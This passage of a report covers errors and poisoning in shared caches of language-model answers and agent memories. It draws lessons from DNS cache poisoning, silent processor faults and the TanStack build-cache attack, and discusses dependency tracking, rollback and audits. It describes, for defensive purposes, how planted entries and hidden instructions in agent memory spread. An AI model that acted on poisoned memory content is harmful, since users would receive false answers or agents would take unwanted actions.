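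Separating caches by larger groups, such as companies, preserves more reuse than separating them by person. Suppose 400 people, spread evenly over 20 companies, send 1,000 queries that need the same subanswer. One shared cache computes the subanswer once and has 999 hits. Separate company caches compute it 20 times and have 980 hits, and a planted entry can reach only about 50 queries. Separate caches for each person have 600 hits, and a planted entry can reach only the attacker. Popular subanswers therefore lose little reuse when each company has its own cache, but a subanswer that only two people need, in different companies, loses all of it.

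Company caches would also limit the spread of accidental errors. If each company's computation has an independent 1% chance of error, the standard deviation of the number of wrong answers falls from 99.5 to about 22. The benefit would be smaller if the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

*Where the Savings Go* (2026), which also deals with information leaks through response times, recommends drawing the boundaries around groups that trust each other. The company running the model may not know where those boundaries are, because it sees only customer accounts, and a single account could belong to an app with thousands of unrelated users. The paper therefore recommends letting the app supply the label that separates its users.

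Another option is to share only entries that someone has checked. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* describes caches with two tiers, one built in advance from old query logs and one filled by live requests. The design is meant for efficiency, but an operator could share the first tier with everyone and keep the second within each group. The operator would have to review entries before sharing them, because the old logs could also contain attackers' requests. Reviewing would be most worthwhile for popular questions, which attackers are also most likely to choose.

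Separating entries by who asked the question does much less against false sources. If 20 companies' systems all retrieve the same altered web page, each may store the same false subanswer in its own cache. Most agent memories already belong to a single user, but the attacks in MPBench still worked because the user's own agent read the planted content. To contain such an attack, a system also has to separate entries by where their information came from.

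## What happened in older shared systems

The attacks on semantic caches and agent memories all took place in experiments, but older shared systems have gone wrong in real use, and the people who ran or repaired them have published dates and figures. Three well-documented cases involve internet name servers, faulty processors and a software build cache. None of these systems stored model answers, but the cases show how a shared error spreads, how people notice it and what it takes to clear up.

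### Forged records in name servers

To open example.com, a browser needs the site's numerical address. It gets this from a name server, which looks up the address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and caches it for other users. If the cached address is false, everyone who uses that server to reach the site goes to the wrong machine until the entry expires or someone deletes it. Email can be misdirected in the same way, according to CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008), a warning from a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws.

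To plant a false address, an attacker has to reply to the name server's query before the real source does. The reply must carry the same 16-bit number as the query, and there are 65,536 possible numbers, so a forger needs 32,768 guesses on average. Some programs made guessing easier by choosing predictable numbers. Others sent several copies of the same query at once, each with its own number, and a forged reply could match any of them. A batch of 256 forged replies has a 0.4% chance of including the right number when one query is waiting, but about a 63% chance of matching at least one when 256 are waiting.

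The cache used to give some protection, because a server that already has a record doesn't look it up again. After a failed attack, the true record usually went into the cache, and the attacker had to wait for it to expire. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way around this. The attacker requests made-up names such as a1.example.com and a2.example.com, which are never in the cache, so each one gives the attacker another chance to send forged replies. A successful forgery can also include a false record that affects the whole domain. US-CERT's *TA08-190B*, a government alert, warned that tools could reliably poison any chosen domain on most name-server software.

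The flaw affected products from many companies. Clegg (2008), in *CERT VU#800113 Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning*, listed BIND and software from Cisco, Juniper and Microsoft as vulnerable, and only three programs as safe. The developers therefore prepared their fixes in secret. According to a timeline from DNS-OARC, an organisation of DNS operators and researchers, the developers met on 31 March, released patches together on 8 July and planned to withhold the details until 6 August. Someone publicly guessed the flaw on 21 July, so operators had 13 days instead of the planned 29 to install the patches before the details came out.

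The patches made name servers send each question from a random port, a number the computer uses to deliver the reply to the right program. A forger then had to guess the port as well, which raised the number of combinations from 65,536 to about 4 billion. However, CERT/CC warned that some routers rewrite port numbers and can make them predictable again, so even a correctly installed patch could lose much of its benefit.

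Random ports make a forgery less likely to succeed, but they don't help a server recognise one. With the DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC), a domain's owner signs its records cryptographically, so a server that checks the signature rejects a forged record even if the attacker has guessed every number. *CVE-2008-1447* (2008), published by BIND's developer, ISC, called DNSSEC "the only full solution".

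CERT/CC described what attackers could do but did not count victims, so its warning is evidence only of how many people one bad record could reach. A shared cache of model answers has the same weakness, but most of its answers have no owner who could sign them. Sazerac could sign a statement of its headquarters' location, but nobody has similar authority to certify which of two film directors is older. The cache's operator could sign every entry to stop outsiders from altering the store directly, but the system could still sign its own model's mistakes.

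### Processors that miscalculate

A faulty processor can return a wrong result without crashing or reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In 2021, engineers at Facebook (now Meta) described a case in which files went missing from a database. A program calculated each compressed file's size before unpacking it, and on one machine the result was sometimes zero. When it was zero, the program left the file out of its output. Other programs failed later when they tried to use the missing files. *Unreliability At Scale* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) reproduces much of the engineers' account.

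The faulty machine's logs looked normal. Several teams had to record every step on every machine involved to find it, and they traced the problem to one core, a part of the processor that runs programs independently. When rounding down, core 59 correctly calculated 1.1⁵² as 142 but always gave 0 for 1.1⁵³ instead of 156, so a test that used other numbers could easily have passed.

Google also found processor cores that sometimes gave wrong results, which *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) called "mercurial". Extracts in DSHR's Blog put the rate at a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines. Google's engineers discovered them after a harmless change to a shared software library made servers use some rare instructions more often, and a data-processing system began to give wrong answers. Some errors reached stored data. One corrupted a database index, so the answer to a query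 could be right or wrong depending on which copy of the database it came from. Another made a storage system lose data that was still in use.

One processor core made a mistake when encrypting data and reversed it when decrypting. A test on that core would have recovered the original text, but decrypting the data on any other machine produced gibberish. Similarly, a cached answer can pass a check by the model that wrote it because the model may repeat its mistake when checking.

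Newer chips still have this problem. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimated that about 1,000 per million chips at Google silently corrupt data. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 across 11 types of machine. It showed no clear improvement in recent generations. Meta (2025) also reported about one silent fault per thousand devices.

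In Google's tests, the median faulty processor produced one wrong output per 1,220 hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. A short test can easily miss an error that rare. But in a fleet of a million processors, 1,000 with this error rate would produce about 20 wrong outputs a day.

Mitra and colleagues also recorded how Google found the machines with defective chips on one widely used type of server. These include machines whose defects caused crashes as well as those that silently corrupted data:

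| How Google found the defect | Share of defective machines |
|---|---|
| Tests before the machine started work | 12% |
| Later tests, during quiet periods or repairs | 29% |
| Crashes and other suspicious events | 49% |
| Checks built into important services | 10% |

So 88% of the defective machines had passed the tests meant to keep them out of service. One way Google finds such machines is to look for operating system crashes that cluster on one core. For example, it may flag a core that has at least 80% of a machine's crashes in a 30-day period, if there are at least five crashes spread across at least three parts of the code, because repeated crashes in the same part are more likely to come from a software bug. Over 70% of the cores flagged this way turned out to corrupt data silently, and fewer than 10% had no such fault that Google could find. An operator could look for bad cache entries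 in a similar way, by checking whether wrong answers to different questions share an entry, but only if the system records which entries each answer used.

Operators of large fleets now keep testing machines after they enter service. Meta (2022) compared tests that ran for several minutes during maintenance with tests that ran for less than a second alongside normal work. Both kinds of test found about 70% of the faults, but the short tests took about 15 days to find them and the long tests took six months. Another 23% showed up only in the long tests and 7% only in the short ones. At the time, each machine had a long test about every 180 days. By 2025, Meta was testing its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days and had begun searching records of software errors for signs of faulty cores.

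Standard tests can still miss faults that appear only with particular data. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such tests missed over 60% of defective GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, at ByteDance. The team instead reruns the exact training work and data that led to a failure, which has helped them deal with 40 incidents.

Taking a faulty chip out of service doesn't repair the data it has already corrupted. Meta warned that engineers may need months to find and fix the errors left in software. Stored subanswers pose the same problem and are harder to check. Any healthy processor can check 1.1⁵³ by calculating it again, but a language model asked the same question again may repeat its mistake. A checksum, a short code that reveals whether data has changed, could show that "Bardstown" had stayed the same since the cache stored it, but not that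 Bardstown was the right city.

### One poisoned entry in a build cache

TanStack is a set of open-source software libraries for building websites. It uses GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs to test and release software automatically. These jobs share a cache so they don't have to download the same components each time. The key for each cache entry depends on the file that lists the required components, so two jobs with the same list get the same entry.

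In May 2026, an attacker used this cache to publish malicious versions of TanStack's libraries. TanStack's *Postmortem*, published the same day, describes how. The attacker proposed a change to the code, as anyone can with an open-source project, and a job that measures the software's size ran the proposed code before anyone had reviewed it. A developer had tried to give this job read-only access, but the restriction did not apply to the cache. The attacker's code altered the stored components, and the job saved them under the key that the release job would later look up.

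| Time on 11 May (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:29 | The job saves the poisoned entry |
| 11:31 | The attacker removes the malicious code from the proposal and closes it |
| 19:15–19:16 | Two unrelated changes start two release jobs, and both load the entry |
| 19:20–19:26 | Malware from the entry publishes 84 malicious versions of 42 packages |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack |
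| About 21:00 | A scan of all 295 TanStack packages confirms which ones are affected |
| 21:30 | TanStack identifies the cache as the route and deletes all its entries |

The entry was in the cache for ten hours and did no damage for nearly eight of them. Only two jobs loaded it, but its indirect reach was much larger. The 84 versions went to npm, a public registry where programmers worldwide get JavaScript packages. TanStack did not know how many people had installed them. The malware also searched for other packages that its victims could publish and infected those too. By the end of the day, the security research group Unit 42 had documented 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages.

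TanStack had no alerts of its own for unexpected releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. It noticed within 20 minutes according to its summary, or after about 30 judging by its timeline. The malware happened to break the project's tests, which made the attack easier to spot. TanStack thought a more careful attacker could have continued for hours longer. Checking who had published the packages would not have helped. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), the official US record of the flaw, the malware published them under TanStack's legitimate identity.

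The cache entries were easy to delete, but TanStack could remove almost none of the affected packages itself, because npm doesn't let publishers remove a package that other packages depend on. TanStack could only mark the versions as deprecated and ask npm's staff to remove them, so people could still install them for hours longer. The rule exists for a good reason, since removing a package can break other people's software, but here it delayed the removal of the malicious packages that others were most likely to use.

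Some of the damage came days later. Malicious code ran on machines at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, at 19:21, about a minute after the first packages appeared. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the code leaked login credentials, and the company replaced all but one, which it overlooked. On 14 May, attackers used that credential to start copying the company's code, and they later demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay. It found no unauthorised access to its customers' production systems, but its investigation lasted until 27 May. TanStack had deleted the original cache entry on the first day, too late to prevent this. Correcting a cached answer is also too late for anyone who has already acted on it, such as an agent that has sold shares.

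In June 2026, GitHub closed the route the attacker used by stopping less trusted jobs from changing a cache they share with other jobs. In July, its tool for proposing software updates began waiting until a new version is three days old, except for security fixes. Since the TanStack attack became public within about half an hour, that delay would have protected users who relied on the tool for their updates. An operator could also delay sharing new cached answers between users, but this would help only if someone checked the answers in the meantime.

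The TanStack cache, like a cache of model answers, used a key that identified the request but couldn't show whether the stored result was correct. The release jobs looked up the right key and got malware. TanStack could empty the cache and download the original components again from their publishers, but a cached model answer usually has no original to download.

### Why errors in an AI cache could go unreported

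A similar incident in an AI service would probably be harder to notice. Engineers looked for a cause because files were missing and tests failed, but a wrong cached answer may look like an ordinary mistake by the model. The user often can't tell that it came from a cache, or that other people received it too.

Suppose 500 people get final answers over a month that rely on the same stored entry, which gives the wrong headquarters, and 2% of them complain. The operator receives ten complaints, perhaps among thousands about other mistakes. One is about the population of a city and another about the election of a mayor, so the operator has little reason to connect them. Unless the system recorded which entries each answer used, the operator may correct a few answers and never find the wrong entry. With that record, the operator could see that all ten answers used it.

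Meta describes a related problem in systems that run trained AI models, where errors from faulty chips can affect thousands of users. Automatic monitoring can detect large deviations more easily than small ones, which take extensive debugging to find. A stored subanswer that named a plausible but wrong city would be even harder to detect this way, because the text could look normal.

An operator that does find such an error may decide not to publish it. Google reported its problem with mercurial cores but withheld the exact error rates for business reasons. Silent errors are hard to count even when operators cooperate fully. An article on silent chip errors from SIGARCH, a society of computer-architecture researchers, raises the question of "how to measure the silence?" A lack of public reports about wrong answers from AI caches would therefore be weak evidence that such answers are rare.

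## Tracing, withdrawing and auditing stored answers

An operator can easily delete a stored subanswer that turns out to be wrong, but finding the answers that used it is harder. That requires a dependency record, a log of which stored results were used to produce each later result.

### Following one error through the graph

Suppose a system has two sources, a company profile and an atlas. It has used them to produce three subanswers and four final answers. (The example leaves out the steps that identify each brand's maker.)

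| Result | What it used | Stored value | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subanswer A: city of Sazerac's headquarters | Company profile | Bardstown | New Orleans |
| Subanswer B: country of Sazerac's headquarters | A and the atlas | United States | United States |
| Subanswer C: population of Baton Rouge | Atlas | About 227,000 | Stays in service |
| Final answer 1: city where Blanton's maker has its headquarters | A | Bardstown | New Orleans |
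| Final answer 2: is that city larger than Baton Rouge? | A, C and the atlas | No | Yes |
| Final answer 3: does Fireball's maker have its headquarters in the United States? | B | Yes | Returns to service as it is |
| Final answer 4: does Baton Rouge have over 200,000 people? | C | Yes | Stays in service |

A reviewer finds that the model misread the profile, so subanswer A is wrong. The system can then repair the damage in five steps:

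1. It withdraws A and everything that used A, directly or through another result. That covers B and final answers 1, 2 and 3.
2. It corrects A to New Orleans.
3. It recomputes B, which has to come before final answer 3. The result is the United States again.
4. It returns final answer 3 to service without recomputing it, because its only input hasn't changed.
5. It recomputes final answers 1 and 2, and both change.

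The system has redone four of the seven results. The operator also knows to warn the people who received final answers 1 and 2.

Withdrawal comes first because repairs take time. When Zhao and colleagues skipped it in a test of their repair method for agent memories, the repair took about half as long, but every affected item stayed in service until the repair finished.

### Older programs that track dependencies

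In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores each belief with its justifications, each of which is a set of other beliefs that together support it. *PACMI* (2026), which applies the idea to agent memory, explains that when a justification fails, the program relabels the beliefs that depended on it. A belief with a second, intact justification can stay. If a trade register also listed Sazerac as an American company, subanswer B would still be supported without A and would not need to be recomputed. Two beliefs can't stay only because they support each other, since support has to lead back to something outside the circle.

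Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. B's label would contain two sets, one with the profile and the atlas and the other with the trade register. If the profile turns out to be unreliable, the program can ignore the set that includes it and immediately determine that B still holds.

Spark, a widely used system for processing large datasets, keeps a similar record, called lineage, of which operations produced each part of a dataset and from which inputs. If a machine fails and loses some of the data, Spark repeats only the operations needed to rebuild the missing part. Lineage doesn't show that data is wrong, though, so someone has to find the error first.

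Build tools turn a programmer's source files into a finished program. When a file changes, they rebuild whatever depends on it. Some also compare each rebuilt file with the old one and stop if the two are identical, which is often the case when only a comment has changed. Engineers call this early cutoff, and it spared final answer 3.

Recomputation can also wait until a result is needed. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) points to Adapton, a 2014 system that marks dependent results as "dirty" after a change but updates them only on request. This would suit a cache, since many old entries are never requested again.

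Ought proposed a similar approach for human work. In its persistent workspaces, a question stays open after someone has answered it, so that others can improve the answer. If the answer changes, the system passes the new version to the parent workspace, which asked the question, and marks the parent "stale". Another person then decides whether the parent's own answer should change. If it does, the next workspace up becomes stale too. The system would also track which workspaces used outside information and mark them when that information changed.

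Ought's *Networks of Workspaces* put caching and persistence in the first stage of a practical system, and tracking outside changes in the second. This did not settle which stale workspace people should work on first. In theory, the system could cycle through all of them. Ought's *Foundations* suggested asking the system itself, with questions like "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?"

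### What a model read and what it used

A build tool can find out exactly which files a compiler read, and the same files normally produce the same output. A language model may read dozens of passages but use only two, and its answer doesn't reliably show which.

*Forget the Lineage* compares two ways of recording dependencies in agent memories. The broad rule counts everything in the model's context, the text it had in front of it, as a source of what it wrote. The narrow rule counts only the three items whose embeddings are closest to the new text. The broad rule can't miss an influence that came through the context, but it links each memory to a great many sources. If a random share *p* of the sources turns out to be bad, a memory that depends on *f* sources escapes withdrawal with probability

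(1−*p*)^*f*.

If 1% of sources are bad, a memory with four sources has a 96% chance of staying in service, while one with 150 has a 22% chance.

In the paper's largest test, a model summarised whole conversations with the help of earlier summaries, so each memory depended on about 180 messages on average. Withdrawing 1% of the messages removed 73.0% of the memories. When the model instead wrote facts from four messages at a time, the same withdrawal removed 3.8%. In a smaller test with 35 planted secrets, the narrow rule removed 56 items and the broad rule removed 526, but the subject of three secrets was still readable in memories the narrow rule had missed.

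Decomposition systems have an advantage here because they look up each subanswer themselves and can log it. It is harder to trace which passages a subanswer depends on. Suppose a model sees four passages at each step along with all its earlier subanswers. Under the broad rule, its third subanswer depends on 12 passages, and withdrawing 1% of passages would withdraw about 11% of such subanswers. Showing the model less text reduces the number of recorded dependencies. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, did this for chat histories by giving the model only the relevant earlier messages instead of always including the latest ones.

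The broad rule is stricter than error correction requires. Someone who asks an assistant to forget a secret wants every trace gone, but the operator of a cache can recheck a suspect entry and keep it if it is right. *TRACE* (2026) does this by listing the memories that a new observation might invalidate, then comparing each one with the original evidence. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a travel itinerary, but a later conversation about trains doesn't. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) suggests labelling links as verified, guessed or unknown, which would show where such checks are most needed.

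A more direct test of influence is to remove a record and run the query again. Gao and colleagues used this to find out which planted memories had caused an agent's bad behaviour. In the simplest version, let Δᵢ be 1 if the answer changes without record *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let Δᵢⱼ be the same for removing records *i* and *j* together. They then calculate

Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ.

If the answer needs both records, the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If both contain the same false fact and either one is enough, the result is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and testing them one at a time would have shown no effect from either. The number of tests rises quickly, because 20 records have 190 pairs. Ordinary variation between runs can also look like influence unless the tester repeats each run.

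Some dependencies can't appear in any list of what the model read. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that stores a list of a person's important contacts, defined as people with at least a certain number of recent meetings. A new meeting can add someone to the list, but the stored answer has no link to a meeting that didn't exist when the list was stored. In the paper's tests, tracking only the groups of records the model had cited missed 16.9% of the items that changed after edits to the records, and 32.4% of those that changed after the person redefined some terms. Tracking whole sources, such as the calendar, missed at most 0.6%, but it also flagged over 99% of the items that hadn't changed, so it amounted to refreshing everything.

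A cached list of whiskey makers based in Bardstown has the same weakness. It depends on every company that the search didn't return.

### Recomputing with a model

Finding the affected results only helps if the system can produce better ones. Xu and colleagues separate the two abilities. Let *m* be the share of changed items that the system fails to notice, *r* the share of recomputed items that come out right, and *a* the share of the remaining changed items that are right anyway. The accuracy on changed items is then

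(1−*m*)*r* + *ma*.

Detecting every change instead of none therefore raises accuracy by *r* − *a*, which can be zero or negative. In one test with the small model Qwen3.5-9B, a person changed the definitions behind some stored items, such as who counts as an important contact. A memory that never detected changes was right on about 7.5% of the changed items. One that detected nearly every change and had the model recompute the values was right on about 6.7%. When ordinary code recomputed the values, all of them were right.

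These items were hard because they involved counting across many records. On facts the model could read from a record, it did nearly as well as the code (89.1% against 90.7% after edits to the records). Stronger models also help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8% of the harder items right when given every relevant record, though this took up to 44,357 tokens per item. Most subanswers resemble the easy items, but code is a safer way to recompute comparisons, totals and lists, which resemble the hard ones.

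Unreliable recomputation also makes early cutoff dangerous. Suppose the system tries to repair subanswer A by asking the same model to reread the same profile, and the model misreads it again and answers Bardstown. A rule that stops when the recomputed answer is unchanged would then put all four affected results back into use. The correction at the start of the chain has to come from a better method than the one that failed.

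The comparison can also go wrong. "New Orleans" and "New Orleans, Louisiana" are different texts with the same meaning, so an exact comparison would trigger needless work. A comparison by meaning avoids this but could treat "the Alps" and "the Swiss Alps" as the same, which would end the repair too early.

### Copies outside the record

Language models reword information, so a search for the original wording may miss later restatements. In a conversation that Ohrimenko describes, a user mentions living in Paris and later wants the assistant to forget it. Deleting the two messages that state this isn't enough, because someone could still infer the city from two later replies. A record of which messages were in the context when the model wrote each reply would make it possible to find both of those replies.

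A copy can also survive without being easy to find. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) deleted the messages that stated a secret, along with everything derived from them. Assistants whose memory stored conversations message by message could then answer 57–60% of questions about the secrets, down from 91–95%. But the same models answered 96–99% when given the related messages that remained. These secrets were true, so other messages supported them, whereas a false subanswer will usually have less support elsewhere. The result still shows that an operator can't confirm a deletion just by asking the system a question and getting no answer.

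*memorywire* (2026) compares seven ways of cleaning a memory after an attack. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source worked best, scoring 0.64 on the paper's measure of recovery, while a filter for suspicious wording scored 0.036. No automatic method could remove an instruction hidden inside a legitimate memory without also losing legitimate memories, and the paper recommends leaving such entries to a person.

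Long chains of derived results need very complete records, because even a few missing links can leave many affected items in service. The method of Zhao and colleagues withdrew every affected item when the records were complete. When they deleted 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in service, and when they deleted 5%, 61.8% did. These figures are close to what one would expect if each item depended on a single chain of about 20 links. The chance of losing at least one of 20 links is 18% when 1% are deleted and 64% when 5% are.

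### Tests of tracing and rollback

Agents seldom have a way to undo a memory error. *Always-On Agents* found in June 2026 that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered some form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Two later papers, which share some authors, measured how well tracing and repair work and what resources they require.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that check items such as software libraries and then publish them. In one case, an agent had verified a library built on an AI model signed with a particular key. Many sessions later, the user mentioned that the key was no longer valid. The notice named only the key, so nothing connected it to the stored verdict on the library. An agent that remembered separate facts published 62% of the items with a hidden failure of this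 kind. Letting it see its entire memory at once reduced this only to 25%.

Their remedy, Tether, adds one field to each stored verdict that lists the exact versions it depends on. Before the agent sees a verdict, a program follows these links through the whole memory. If any linked item has failed or has a newer version, the program presents the verdict as unsettled and the agent checks again. With Tether, agents published only 0.3% of the items with hidden failures and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Discarding all verdicts after any failure was just as safe but needed 32% more checks than Tether.

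The result depends on recording each link when the system stores the verdict. When users described the links in a separate session, the model that wrote the memory missed some of them, and the share of bad items published rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested a way to repair an agent's work after it has given a wrong answer. They planted faulty memories in 150 shopping, travel and customer-support tasks and gave the repair program a list of the faulty ones. The program traces what depended on them, keeps results that have other support, and reruns only the steps that matter for the answer. It produced a correct answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% when a language model chose what to repair, and it used 42% fewer model calls.

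When the researchers repeated the request with the repaired memory, 26.6% of the answers the program had corrected were wrong again, compared with 12.1% of those the language model had corrected. Rerunning nearly every step reduced the program's rate to 7.1% but took 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7. The narrow rerun seems to be the main reason failures returned. The program's test for other support is also lenient, since a travel plan with a destination and a budget can pass if one good source supports the destination, but dropping that test barely changed the share of failures that returned.

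### Answers and actions already outside the system

Withdrawing or recomputing a stored answer does not inform users who have already read the wrong one. The operator can use a dependency record to send corrections to the right people if the system also recorded who received each answer. Recomputing the affected answers first reduces the number of messages, because many turn out to be unchanged.

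Actions are a bigger problem. Wang, Yu and colleagues note that their method repairs only the agent's own records and can't undo an action such as a payment. When a stored belief turns out to be false, the program in *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) withdraws beliefs derived from it and sets summaries aside for rebuilding. It logs reversible actions for cancellation, but it can only list irreversible ones as damage done.

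MemTX therefore also checks before the action. Agents first store new information as a draft, and the program blocks irreversible actions while relevant drafts are pending. Of the nine methods tested, only MemTX led to no harmful actions with any of the five models, in cases that the researchers had designed around such failures. This safeguard is still fairly loose, because even its strictest setting requires only that some record available to the agent has passed every check, whether or not the action depends on that record. A system with a dependency record could do better by rechecking each subanswer behind a decision, such as an order to sell shares, just before carrying it out.

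### Which entries to check first

All these repairs begin with someone finding an error. An audit looks for errors by checking a selection of entries, and since checks cost money, the operator has to choose which entries to include. A sensible order is by expected harm:

chance that the entry is wrong × expected future uses × harm per wrong use.

Take three made-up entries:

| Entry | Chance it is wrong | Expected uses | Harm per wrong use | Expected harm |
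|---|---|---|---|---|
| A film director's birthplace | 30% | 10 | $1 | $3 |
| A company's headquarters | 2% | 1,000 | $1 | $20 |
| A supplier's bank details | 0.5% | 40 | $500 | $100 |

The birthplace is 60 times as likely to be wrong as the bank details, but it should be checked last. Expected uses should include indirect ones, which an operator can estimate from the dependency record. An entry that nobody looks up any more may still matter if a frequently used entry depends on it.

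The cost of each check also affects which one to do first. If confirming the bank details takes a $20 phone call and confirming the headquarters takes a 10-cent search, the operator gets more for each dollar by starting with the headquarters. The order hardly matters if there is enough money for both.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of an error, and a dependency record helps with that as well. Suppose 1% of entries are wrong. An answer fails half the time if it uses a wrong entry and 5% of the time otherwise. If two randomly chosen answers that share an entry both turn out to be wrong, the chance that the entry is at fault rises from 1% to

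(0.01 × 0.5²) / (0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.05²) ≈ 50%.

A third wrong answer raises it to 91%. The calculation assumes that the answers have no other common cause of failure, such as a second shared entry.

Ranking can't uncover errors in entries that the operator wrongly believes to be safe. Some of the budget should therefore go to a random sample, which also allows an unbiased estimate of the error rate, as in Surplus.

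### Spot-checks and credibility

In volunteer computing, people lend their home computers to a project such as the search for extraterrestrial radio signals. Some of those computers return wrong results, through faults or sabotage. In 2002 Luis Sarmenta analysed a defence that needs little extra computation, in which the project sometimes hands out a job whose answer it already knows. If a computer gets such a job wrong, the project gives it no more work and discards all its earlier results.

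Let *q* be the share of jobs that are spot-checks and *s* the share of jobs on which a saboteur gives a wrong result. If the saboteur can't tell which jobs are checks, the chance that it survives *n* jobs is

(1 − *qs*)^*n*.

If 10% of jobs are checks, a saboteur that cheats on 20% of its jobs has a 13% chance of surviving 100 jobs and a 0.2% chance of surviving 300. One that cheats on only 1% of its jobs has a 74% chance of surviving 300, but it does far less damage.

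Sarmenta used this trade-off to give each computer a credibility score, an estimate of the chance that its results are right. If a fraction *f* of the computers are saboteurs, the chance that a computer's result is wrong after it has passed *k* checks is at most

*f* / [2.718 × *k*(1−*f*)].

The worst case is a saboteur that cheats about once in every *k* + 1 jobs, where *k* is the number of checks it has passed, since cheating more often would probably get it caught. If 5% of the computers are saboteurs and a computer has passed 20 checks, the chance that its result is wrong is at most about 0.1%. If a result isn't credible enough, the project gives the same job to another computer and compares the two results.

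A cache operator could score each source of entries, such as a model, a search tool or a website, by mixing in subquestions with known answers. If a source failed too many of these, the operator would use the dependency record to find that source's other entries. Discarding all of a model's entries after one mistake would be far too strict, because every model makes mistakes.

Model errors are also less evenly spread than Sarmenta's formula assumes. CacheSpec handled most finance questions well but failed repeatedly on a few formulas with ambiguous units. A model could pass hundreds of checks on capital cities and still get those formulas wrong. Scoring each kind of question separately would help, as would drawing the checks from questions users actually ask.

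### What makes a second check independent

Suppose two producers are each right 90% of the time and give the same answer. If their errors are independent, and any two wrong answers happen to match, the chance that the shared answer is right is

0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 98.8%.

Now suppose that when one producer is wrong, the other makes the same mistake 80% of the time. Both are then wrong on 8% of questions and both right on 88%, so their agreement raises the chance of a correct answer only from 90% to 91.7%. If they always make the same mistakes, agreement leaves the chance at 90%.

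Checking an entry with the same model and the same sources is often close to that last case. If the model misread the company profile because of a confusing sentence, the same sentence may mislead it again. If the profile is out of date, even a correct reading gives the old city.

Checking a stored answer with a different model may catch a misreading of the source, but the model can't tell from that source alone that it is out of date. A different source may reveal an outdated fact, even to the same model. Guarding against both errors therefore requires a different model and a second source that didn't copy from the first. Two news articles based on one press release count as one source. The check should also start from the question alone, because a model that sees the stored answer may look for passages that support it.

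A dependency record can reveal some checks that aren't independent. If an entry and the evidence used to check it both trace back to the same page or earlier subanswer, the check adds little. This matters most when a system can search its own past answers, because a false entry could then be counted as evidence for itself. Doyle's rule against circular support is a good model here. The record can't reveal that two models learned the same mistake in training, so where an error would be serious, a person should compare the entry with an original document.

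### Before storage, at each use or afterwards

An operator can check an entry when the system stores it, each time a query uses it, or later in an audit. Consider a cache that stores 1,000 entries in a month and gets 10,000 hits, with an audit of 5% of the hits:

| When the check happens | Checks per month | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before storage | 1,000 | Answers that are wrong from the start | False hits, later changes, harmful combinations of entries |
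| At each use | 10,000 | False hits and stale entries as well | Whatever the checker also gets wrong |
| Afterwards | 500 | The same errors, in the hits it samples | Errors outside the sample, and harm already done |

Checking answers before storing them wastes effort on entries that are never reused. A thorough check at each use can take as much computation as producing the answer afresh, which defeats the purpose of the cache. Audits don't delay users, and the operator can choose how much computation to devote to them, but a faulty entry will cause some wrong answers before an audit finds it.

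Some of the checks at each use need little computation. Tether follows stored links without calling a model, and comparing an entry's age with a fixed lifetime takes even less work. These tests can't find new errors, but they can stop the system from using anything that depends on a known error. When an audit finds a bad entry, they therefore protect every later query that would have relied on it, directly or through any number of other entries.

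An operator could therefore run these quick tests on every hit, have a different model check an entry against a second source once many queries reuse it, and audit a random sample of the rest. If an answer will trigger a payment or another irreversible action, the operator should run the full check first, even if the entry has passed every earlier check.
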